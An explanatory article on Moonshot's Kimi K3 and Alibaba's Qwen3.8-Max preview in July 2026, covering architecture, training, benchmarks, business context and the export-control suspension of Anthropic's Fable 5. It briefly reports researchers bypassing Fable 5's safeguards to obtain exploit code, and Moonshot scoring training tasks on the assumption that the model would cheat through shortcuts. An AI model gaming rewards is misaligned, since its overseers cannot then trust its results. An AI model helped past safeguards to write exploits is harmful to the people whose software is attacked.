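# Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max preview and Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026

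## What were Qwen, Kimi and their American rivals in mid-July 2026?

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an AI model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to let anyone download the parameters. Three days later, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and called it second only to Claude Fable 5, the strongest model that the American company Anthropic then offered to the public. The two announcements led much of the press to ask whether Chinese companies had caught up with the leading American ones and were about to give these models away.

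### Parameters, tokens and open weights

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are large language models, programs that write text and code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies bill for the use of their models by the token. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Kimi K3 has a context window of one million tokens, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). That is enough for several long novels.

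A parameter is a number that a model learns in training. The training software compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To have the model, someone needs only the finished numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them.

The total number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Feng (2026) wrote in *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5* that higher figures generally indicate stronger models. This rule of thumb works fairly well within one family of models but rather badly between companies, because training data and methods matter too. Nor can readers use it to compare the Chinese models with the American ones, since Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of theirs.

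The total also doesn't show how much computation a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an analysis in an AI newsletter, puts the number at 16 of 896 experts, so most of the parameters are idle for any given token. The parameters in use are called active parameters, and their number largely determines how much computation the token takes. The total determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory. At one byte per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than any single AI chip can hold.

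"Weights" is another word for parameters. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them for download under a licence, so that other people can run the model on their own machines and modify it. Newspapers often call this "open source", although the training data is usually not included. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's computers through an app or an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another). The developer can change, restrict or switch off a closed model, but cannot do that to copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

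Alibaba's July 19 release was a preview, an early version that a developer offers while still changing the model, so its test results may not hold for the finished product. It was available only through Alibaba's own services, and the company promised to release open weights later.

### How Arena and Artificial Analysis score models

Two outside scoreboards come up constantly in arguments about these models, and they measure quite different things.

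Arena is a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two models answer it side by side without their names showing, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Only then does the site reveal which models they were. A simple percentage of wins would be unfair, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look better than it is. Arena instead gives every model a rating, and its software looks for the set of ratings that makes the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. Statisticians know this as a Bradley–Terry model. If A and B have the ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected share of A's wins over B is

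1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes between them. With a lead of 100 points, the higher-rated model should win about 64%, and with a lead of 400 points, about 91%. A lead of 10 points, which can be enough for a higher place in the table, means 51.4%. The gap between two ratings and the margin of error that Arena prints next to them are therefore more informative than the rank.

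Votes also reflect what people like on a quick reading. Voters have tended to favour long, neatly formatted answers, and Arena applies a statistical correction for this bias. The site keeps separate tables for different kinds of work, such as building web pages, and a model can lead one table while ranking much lower in another.

Artificial Analysis is an independent firm that tests models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its Intelligence Index combines the results into a single number. The version the firm introduced in January 2026 drew on ten benchmarks in four equally weighted groups: agentic work (tasks in which a model takes many steps with tools), coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. The benchmarks ranged from graduate-level science questions to a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for confident wrong answers. Two models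 with the same score may be good at different things. The firm replaces benchmarks when they become too easy for models, and scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

### Alibaba and Moonshot

Alibaba introduced its first Qwen model in 2023, under the name Tongyi Qianwen. In March 2026 it merged Qwen, its research unit Tongyi Lab and three other AI teams into one business group, Alibaba Token Hub, led directly by its chief executive, Eddie Wu, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026).

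Alibaba had published the weights of many smaller Qwen models, but it kept the weights of the largest ones private and sold access to them through its cloud business. Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, was still available only as a service, so Interconnects regarded the promise of open weights for Qwen3.8-Max as a real change of policy. The same article ranked eight AI developers by the strength of their best model in mid-July and put Alibaba, with Qwen3.7-Max, last. The ranking is one well-informed writer's rough judgement, but it gives some idea of how large a jump Alibaba was claiming when it said its next model was second in the world.

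Moonshot AI is much younger and smaller than Alibaba. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had also worked at Meta and Google, co-founded it in early 2023. The company's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album, and its models and chatbot are all called Kimi. In July 2025 it published the weights of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. It released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. *Alibaba Backed Moonshot AI Upgrades Its Flagship Model* (Hassan, 2026) presented that release as a move to get in ahead of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

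Before Moonshot released Kimi K3, its annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions and contracts projected over a year) rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). *Moonshot AI*, a company profile by Sacra, reports that overseas revenue passed domestic revenue in February 2026.

Alibaba and Moonshot were rivals, but Alibaba also owned a good part of Moonshot. Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) records that it invested about $0.8 billion for a stake of about 36%, in preferred stock (shares whose holders usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders do). At that price, the whole of Moonshot was worth roughly $2.2 billion.

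The press still cited the 36% figure in July 2026, but it was probably out of date by then. Moonshot had since raised more money by issuing new shares, which reduces the percentage held by any owner who does not buy enough of them. Yicai Global (2026) reported in May that China Mobile and the Beijing AI Industry Fund had become shareholders. Alibaba also invested in several of the later rounds but did not disclose how much, as Chen (2026) notes in *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba’s strategic investments are paying off*. Alibaba's stake in July 2026 might therefore have been well below 36% or close to it. Moonshot was then closing a funding round at a valuation of more than $30 billion, which made each percentage point worth at least $300 million.

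A column in the Chinese outlet DoNews, *一把爆赚千亿，阿里投遍AI，能否再造阿里系* (2026), described Alibaba as a shareholder in Moonshot, a competitor, and a possible supplier if Moonshot rented the computers it needed from Alibaba's cloud. By this account, a success for Kimi was at least partly good news for Alibaba, even in the week when Alibaba was trying to draw attention to Qwen.

Other Chinese contenders that July were Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), MiniMax and DeepSeek. Z.ai had GLM-5.2, DeepSeek had V4, and MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. Alibaba had also backed Z.ai and MiniMax.

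### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Both Chinese companies compared their models with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the first wide release from a significantly more powerful class of models, which Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous to release. When Kimi K3 came out five weeks later, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) still called Fable 5 the most advanced model widely available.

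Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are built on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. In Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers screen for requests that could help an attacker. When they block one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Some comparisons in Moonshot's launch material refer to "Fable 5 (with fallback)", which presumably means that Opus 4.8 answered whenever the classifiers blocked a request.

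Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to the Fable and Mythos models on June 12, which required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to a statement from that day that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. The Reuters story on Kimi K3, which the Straits Times ran as *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), describes this loosely as the US government withdrawing the models over security concerns.

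Anthropic writes that the government had been alarmed by a report from Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Moonshot model already in use before Kimi K3. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also says the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

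Washington lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on July 1 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The outage had lasted less than three weeks and ended more than two weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, so Alibaba and Moonshot were comparing their models with one that people could use.

Interconnects ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol second, behind Fable 5 and ahead of Kimi K3. Sobhan reports that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. But by the time Moonshot launched Kimi K3, outside firms had tested Sol and could compare the two.

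### May to September 2026

The July announcements fell around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI gathering, where President Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech. Reuters dates the Kimi K3 launch to July 17, while the Beijing Municipal Government and Interconnects date it to July 16. Moonshot soon had more customers than it could serve, and late on July 19 it stopped taking new individual subscriptions, according to DoNews. Osawa, in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that the company had submitted its application for a stock market listing.

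| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max as a service, without open weights |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The US government imposes export controls; Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for all users |
| June 30 | The US government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| July 16 | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| July 19 | Alibaba previews Qwen3.8-Max during the Shanghai conference; Moonshot pauses new subscriptions |
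| July 20 | Alibaba's shares rise |
| July 27 | Date that Moonshot had set for publishing Kimi K3's weights |
| Early September | News emerges of Moonshot's confidential application to list in Hong Kong |

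## What did Moonshot release on July 16, and how does Kimi K3 work?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in two stages. On July 16, 2026, it made the model available on its website, in its phone app and its office and coding programs, and to developers who pay for its API. Its launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), promised to publish the weights by July 27, along with a technical report. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that until then developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, so the articles that called K3 an open model that week were describing a planned release. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on July 27, as a 1.56-terabyte download, and the technical report has the same date.

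Some sources date the launch to July 17, probably because of the time difference. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in summer, so an announcement on the afternoon of July 16 in New York comes out on July 17 in China. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*, cite a post that Moonshot published on the messaging service WeChat on Friday, July 17. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on the design of attention in language models, dates the release of the weights to July 26, perhaps for the same reason.

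### The capacity shortage

On the evening of July 19, three days after the release, Moonshot announced that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and were nearing the limit of its computing clusters. *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026) reproduces the whole statement. Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions, reserved its machines for existing subscribers, and apologised to those it had to turn away. It said it would reopen subscriptions gradually as new capacity arrived, but gave no date. It also planned to sell Kimi Code, its programming tool, separately from the rest of the membership to match capacity to demand more precisely. Moonshot did not mention the API in the statement.

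Moonshot gave no figures for the requests or the size of its clusters, so the pause is only weak evidence of K3's popularity. A small company can run out of machines at a level of demand that a large one could easily handle. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) treated the episode as a sign of the limits Chinese firms face in serving customers worldwide. American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese developers. According to Gordon's Fortune article, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said at the World Economic Forum earlier in the year that the company could not simply scale up its computing and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. Publishing the weights offered one way around the shortage, since other companies could then run K3 on their own machines. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* described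 this as a competitive advantage of open models.

K3's default setting probably made this worse. At launch the model ran only at its maximum "thinking effort", writing out long reasoning before it answered, and every token of that reasoning takes computing time. Moonshot promised to add low and high settings later, and the model card, the data sheet published with the weights, lists them.

### Why a million tokens are expensive

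K3 processes text in a stack of 93 layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The second, nearly always a mixture of experts, then processes each token separately. Most of the savings on long texts come from changes to attention.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of the technical report and the published code, explains the cost of the ordinary method. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The value is the information that the token can pass on, the key describes what kind of information it is, and the query describes what kind would be useful to the token itself. To measure how well a query q matches a key k, the layer multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, which mathematicians write as q·k. The token at position t then gives each earlier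 token i (and itself) a weight. Apart from a scaling constant, that weight is

exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ)

The sum runs over all tokens up to t, so the weights add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

The nth token therefore needs n comparisons, so a text of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 in all. That is 500,500 comparisons for a thousand tokens and about 500 billion for a million, so a text a thousand times as long takes roughly a million times as many. Each layer also repeats this work across many parallel copies of the procedure, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. K3 has 96 heads per layer.

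The other problem is memory, because the computer has to keep every key and value in case a later query matches an earlier token. If each of the 96 heads stores a key and a value of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number, one token takes 49,152 bytes in one layer. Over 93 layers and a million tokens, that comes to about 4.6 terabytes for a single conversation, nearly three times the size of the model's download.

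### Kimi Delta Attention

In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 replaces this growing store with a table of fixed size. Moonshot calls the method Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, and had tried it in Kimi Linear, an experimental 48-billion-parameter model from October 2025. Each head has a table S with 128 rows and 128 columns, or 16,384 numbers, whether the text is ten tokens long or a million.

Linear attention, the simplest method of this kind, stores a key and its value by multiplying every number in the key by every number in the value. This gives another 128-by-128 table, which it adds to S. To read, it multiplies S by a query, which gives a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The work per token no longer depends on the length of the text.

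The catch is that stored values run together. Two keys don't interfere at all only if they are at right angles to each other, and there is room for at most 128 such keys in lists of 128 numbers. KDA limits the damage with this update rule:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the new token's key and value, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged when multiplied by it, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The rule first multiplies each row of the old table by its own number between 0 and 1, taken from the list of 128 numbers αₜ. Rows with a number near 1 keep their contents for a long time, and the others fade within a few tokens. The rule then looks up the new key in the faded table and subtracts some or all of the result. Finally, it writes in the new value. The number βₜ controls the strength of the last two steps.

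Suppose a program sets a variable to 5 and later changes it to 2, and both tokens produce the same key. For simplicity, the values here are single numbers. Plain linear attention adds them, so a later query for the variable returns 7. With KDA and a fading factor of 0.9, the table returns 4.5 for that key just before the update. If βₜ is 1, the rule replaces the 4.5 with 2, and the query returns 2. If βₜ is 0.5, the rule moves the stored value only halfway from 4.5 to 2, and the query returns 3.25. K3 computes αₜ and βₜ from each token, so during training it can learn when to keep old information and when to overwrite it.

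Moonshot tested KDA in small models on three artificial tasks: repeating a sequence backwards, recalling the value paired with one of many keys, and keeping track of a stack of items. At every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, KDA did at least as well as Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method with a single fading rate for the whole table. On the backwards and recall tasks, it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps. Mamba2, which fades old information but cannot erase an outdated value, scored zero on all three tasks by 1,024 tokens. The tasks suit a method built for selective forgetting, so the results show that the update rule works as intended, not that it makes a better language model.

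To make K3 faster, Moonshot changed one detail, setting a minimum of e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, for each fading factor. GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, are fast at multiplying large tables and slow at long chains of small steps, so Moonshot's software processes 16 tokens at a time, which cuts a million consecutive steps to 62,500. Part of that calculation divides by the product of the fading factors. In Kimi Linear, this product could come so close to zero that the result overflowed the chip's number format, and the software had to use a slower method for some of the work. With K3's minimum, the product over 16 tokens stays above e⁻⁸⁰, which is tiny but within the format's range.

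### Three KDA layers to one full-attention layer

A table of 16,384 numbers cannot reliably return the exact wording of text from half a million tokens earlier, so K3 keeps full attention in 24 layers. Tim Rots (2026), who rebuilt the architecture from the technical report, says that three KDA layers and one full-attention layer repeat 23 times, followed by one more full-attention layer.

The full-attention layers store keys and values in a compressed form that the Chinese developer DeepSeek invented. For each token, a layer keeps one list of 576 numbers that all the heads share, and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This takes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer instead of 49,152. The following comparison for a conversation of a million tokens shows how the savings from compression and KDA multiply.

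| Attention in the 93 layers | Added per token | At a million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary attention throughout | 4.6 megabytes | 4.6 terabytes |
| Compressed full attention throughout | 107 kilobytes | 107 gigabytes |
| K3: 24 compressed, 69 KDA | 28 kilobytes, plus a fixed 0.23 gigabytes | 28 gigabytes |

The figures follow from the layer sizes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* and assume two bytes per number. Some software keeps the KDA tables at higher precision and needs a little more memory. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, K3 uses more memory than a model with compressed full attention in every layer, because the fixed tables take up their full space from the first token.

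K3 also doesn't use the position numbers that most models attach to tokens to mark their order. It gets information about order from KDA, which fades older tokens more than recent ones.

*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* mentions similar combinations of layers in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and in MiniMax M1, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* found that about a quarter was the most common share of full-attention layers among the 2026 models it surveyed. Moonshot tested K3 with long inputs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. K3 scored 91.2 when the software condensed the conversation each time it passed 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 when the software kept up to a million tokens uncondensed. The longer context therefore hardly hurt the model, though it didn't help either. The test cannot show how much the KDA layers contributed compared with the other 24.

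### Attention Residuals

Kimi Delta Attention passes information from token to token. K3's other new component passes it from layer to layer. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and the next layer works from that total:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here fₗ is what layer l computes. Every layer's output is added with the same weight, and by layer 90 the contribution of layer 3 is one small part of a large sum. Later layers cannot retrieve it directly.

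With Attention Residuals, a layer takes a weighted average of earlier outputs and learns the weights. Each layer has a list of 7,168 numbers, wₗ, that it acquires in training and that plays the part of a query. The layer compares wₗ with each earlier output b in the same way that attention compares a query with keys. Output n gets the weight

exp(wₗ·bₙ) / Σₘ exp(wₗ·bₘ)

After training, the list wₗ is the same for every token, but the outputs and the weights vary from token to token. Layer 90 may draw mostly on the early layers for one token and mostly on layer 80 for the next.

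Storing the outputs of all 93 layers separately would take a lot of memory, so K3 groups the layers into blocks and adds up the outputs inside each block. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes seven blocks of 12 layers and a last one of nine. A layer can draw on the finished blocks before it, the sum so far in its own block, and the token's representation before any layer processed it. K3 therefore stores at most nine or ten items instead of more than 90.

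Before K3, Moonshot had published experiments in which a model with these blocks matched an ordinary one while using 20% less training computation, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. It is still unclear whether this is the best method. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) objects that Moonshot's method discards the running total at the start of each block, and proposes keeping the total and adding the weighted mixture to it.

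### Choosing 16 of 896 experts

Every layer except the first has its own 896 experts, and its router sends each token to the 16 that score highest. Two more "shared" experts process every token, so the other 896 don't each have to learn what nearly all tokens require. Moonshot calls this design Stable LatentMoE. "Latent" refers to a compression step. K3 internally represents each token as 7,168 numbers and compresses these to 3,584 before sending them to the 16 chosen experts, which halves the data that chips have to send one another.

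*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* and ArxivIQ's summary of the technical report give the corresponding figures for Kimi K2, Moonshot's July 2025 model.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Experts per layer for the router to choose from | 384 | 896 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 16 |
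| Shared experts | 1 | 2 |
| Context window in tokens | 128,000 | 1 million |

K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%, for each token. Moonshot did not disclose the number at launch, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gave an estimate of 50 billion, less than half the true figure. The estimate may have come from multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896, the fraction of experts used for each token, which gives exactly 50 billion. That calculation wrongly assumes that the router can leave any part of the model idle.

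The dimensions on the model card allow a better calculation. Each expert consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. The router chooses from 896 experts in each of 92 layers, and these experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, 98% of the model. The 16 chosen per layer for each token hold about 49 billion parameters over all the layers. The model's other parameters, about 55 billion in the attention layers, the shared experts and a few smaller parts, are used for every token. The model therefore uses about 104 billion parameters per token. Rots's reimplementation gives the same total, 104.1 billion.

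Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. Experts that get slightly more tokens early in training learn more, score higher and get still more, while others get none and stop learning. Uneven loads also waste time, because the experts sit on different chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. Developers counter this by adding a correction, called a bias, to each expert's score. In DeepSeek's widely used version, the bias falls by a small fixed step when an expert has had too many tokens and rises by the same step when it has had too few. With 896 experts, a small step balances the loads too slowly and a large one overcorrects.

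Moonshot's Quantile Balancing calculates the bias directly. For each token, the cutoff is the score of the 17th-ranked expert, the first not selected. The method subtracts this cutoff from a given expert's score to get a margin for each token. Suppose the expert should get three of five tokens, and its margins are 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.6. The fourth-highest margin is −0.3, so a bias of +0.3 lifts exactly three margins above zero. In K3, each expert should get one token in 56.

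The result would be exact only if the cutoffs stayed fixed, but they shift slightly because all the other experts get new biases at the same time and the next batch contains different tokens. The method also needs the margins of all tokens in a batch, which are spread over many chips. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that averaging the answers from separate chips would give the wrong value. Moonshot instead has each chip count the margins in each of a series of narrow ranges, then adds up the counts. The biases stay fixed after training.

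### What the 2.5-fold efficiency gain measures

Moonshot says that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2. The launch post didn't explain the number, but the technical report defines it by how much computation each model's training recipe needs to reach the same validation loss. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text left out of its training data. By that figure, K3's recipe needs about 40% as much computation as K2's to reach the same loss.

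The evidence for this is a chart that plots loss against training computation, with a fitted curve for each model. Developers usually obtain such curves by training models of several sizes and fitting a smooth line to the results. This is a better way to compare recipes than comparing two finished models of different sizes. But the 2.5 figure combines the effects of the architecture, the training data and the training method, and the technical report doesn't say how much each contributed. If the 20% saving from Attention Residuals in the earlier experiments also holds for K3, it accounts for a factor of 1.25 and leaves a factor of 2 for everything else. Better data could account for a good part of that, and it would have helped K2's architecture too.

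The 2.5 figure also doesn't measure how much computation K3 takes to run. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so each token takes about three times as much computation, before counting the savings in attention. And the figure doesn't mean that K3 is 2.5 times as good at anything, because capabilities don't improve in proportion to the drop in loss.

No outsider has reproduced the gain. Rots was able to confirm the parameter counts and check that the fast form of KDA gives the same results as the update rule, but writes that K3's benchmark scores can't be reproduced because the training data is private. The lack of access to that data also makes it hard to check the efficiency claim.

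### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

During the first stage of training, in which K3 learned to predict text, Moonshot lengthened the texts in four steps, from 8,000 tokens to a million. It also trained the model's image-processing part from scratch. When it started from an existing image model instead, training was less stable and the results were no better.

Moonshot then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a reward makes successful approaches more likely. Moonshot ran the reinforcement learning for three kinds of work (general, agentic and coding) at three levels of thinking effort, which produced nine complete models. It controlled effort by setting a token budget for each problem and giving the model a reward of −1 for exceeding it. Training began with the largest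 budget, and Moonshot lowered it step by step to produce the models that think less.

It then merged the nine models, all Moonshot's own, into one by a form of distillation, which usually means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Here the final model, the "student", wrote the text itself. For each token, the software compared the probability the student gave it with the probability given by a "teacher", whichever of the nine models matched the kind of work and the effort level. The reward was the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, with extreme values capped. If the teacher gave a token 60% and the student gave it 30%, the reward was ln 2, or about 0.69. With the percentages reversed, it was about -0.69. This gave the student feedback on its own mistakes, which it would not get by copying finished answers.

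Moonshot created 51.2 million virtual machines for K3's agentic tasks during training and evaluation. Lighter isolation had not been enough, because some of the models' actions crashed the underlying system. A virtual machine can spend up to 98% of its lifetime waiting for the model's next output, so Moonshot built software that suspends one in 133 milliseconds and resumes it in 49.

Moonshot designed the scoring rules on the assumption that the model would try to cheat. In one set of tasks, the model had to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on GPUs, and it lost reward for shortcuts such as storing earlier inputs or calculating less precisely. Web projects that only appeared to work earned no reward. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation.

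Moonshot also trained K3 to tolerate coarse rounding of its parameters, starting from supervised fine-tuning. The published format uses about 4.25 bits for each parameter in the experts that the router chooses from. With the remaining 55 billion parameters at two bytes each, the whole model comes to 1.56 terabytes, the size of the download that Willison found.

In its launch post, Moonshot names two weaknesses that seem to come from this training. The training focused on long, difficult tasks, and K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when an instruction is ambiguous or a minor problem comes up, so Moonshot advises developers to include explicit limits in their instructions. K3 also learned to work with all of its earlier reasoning available. The quality of its answers can become highly unstable if a program doesn't send that reasoning back with the next request, or switches to K3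 from another model mid-session.

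## What did Alibaba preview on July 19?

Alibaba disclosed far less about Qwen3.8-Max than Moonshot had about Kimi K3. It announced the model in a post on X on July 19, 2026, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It said the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and promised open weights "soon". Feng quotes Alibaba as calling the model "one of the most powerful models available today" and "second only to Fable 5".

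Alibaba was more cautious in Chinese than in English. According to IT之家's *阿里千问 Qwen3.8-Max-Preview 最新版本已上线，前端表现获提升* (2026), the company wrote in Chinese that day that the model was improving daily and "may be" the most powerful one apart from Fable 5. The English post had no "may be", and English-language news reports quoted the English post.

The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* reports that Alibaba expected the model to beat Qwen3.7-Max, especially at programming, data analysis and office work. Shuai Bai, a developer on the Qwen team, called it the team's first model above a trillion parameters to handle images, video and documents as well as text. Bai also said that it matched or beat leading closed models at understanding such material, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*.

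### Access at a tenth of the price

Customers could use an early version, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, through Token Plan (Alibaba's subscription for AI models), Qoder (its programming platform) and QoderWork (a companion product for office tasks). All three charged 10% of the standard rate during the trial. Two days later, Alibaba was also directing people to Qwen Studio.

A developer guide by Noqta lists a $75 subscription plan with 100,000 credits and a $200 plan with 250,000. It also lists a lower price between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Beijing time, at a fiftieth of the standard rate, or a fifth of the daytime preview price. Alibaba presumably had more idle machines overnight. Those hours are 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. in New York, so American developers could get the lowest price during most of their working day. The preview also worked inside Anthropic's Claude Code and several other programming assistants,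 so developers could keep their usual tools.

According to Noqta's guide, Token Plan also barred automated backend use and batch processing, in which a program sends many requests without a person at the keyboard. Benchmark firms test models this way. Artificial Analysis, for example, used about 97 million output tokens to run Qwen3.7-Max through its index in May. If the guide describes the terms correctly, a firm couldn't have run a test like that on the preview with an ordinary subscription and would have needed Alibaba's cooperation.

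### What Alibaba left out

SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it’s second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Alibaba published no model card, active parameter count, benchmark scores or task-by-task comparison with its previous model. Alibaba also gave no release date or licence terms for the open weights. On July 21, TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed the architecture or training data either.

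Without the number of active parameters, outsiders could not estimate whether the model would be cheap to run once the discount ended. Without a licence, companies could not tell whether they would be allowed to build products on the weights. If Alibaba had published scores of its own choosing, they would not have proved its claim about Fable 5, but outsiders would have known which tests to repeat.

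SiliconANGLE contrasts the preview with Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba released in May with a full set of results. One widely quoted result was a score of 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, though the same model scores 47 on a later version of the index. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an AI newsletter article, ranks the model first among Chinese models and fifth or seventh overall, depending on how one counts its rivals' reasoning settings.

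Alibaba's own results for Qwen3.7-Max were also specific. In one trial, the model worked for 35 hours on a small program for a chip it had not seen in training. It made 1,158 tool calls, tested 432 pieces of code and produced a version about ten times as fast as a standard one. Nobody outside the company had confirmed this result.

Alibaba's July 19 preview of Qwen3.8-Max gave the model's parameter count but no scores. In May, Alibaba had published scores for Qwen3.7-Max but did not disclose its size, architecture or training data.

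| | Qwen3.7-Max in May | Kimi K3 on July 16 | Qwen3.8-Max preview on July 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | Not disclosed | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active parameters | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Architecture | Not disclosed | Outlined in the launch post | Not disclosed |
| Developer's own test results | Published | Published | None |
| Open weights | No | Promised by July 27 | Promised "soon" |

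Moonshot may also have left out the licence. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded the week after the K3 launch, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect said he did not think Moonshot had committed to any particular terms.

### From closed flagships to open weights

Promising open weights was a bigger departure for Alibaba than for Moonshot. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Alibaba had not published the weights of any Max model since the line began in January 2025.

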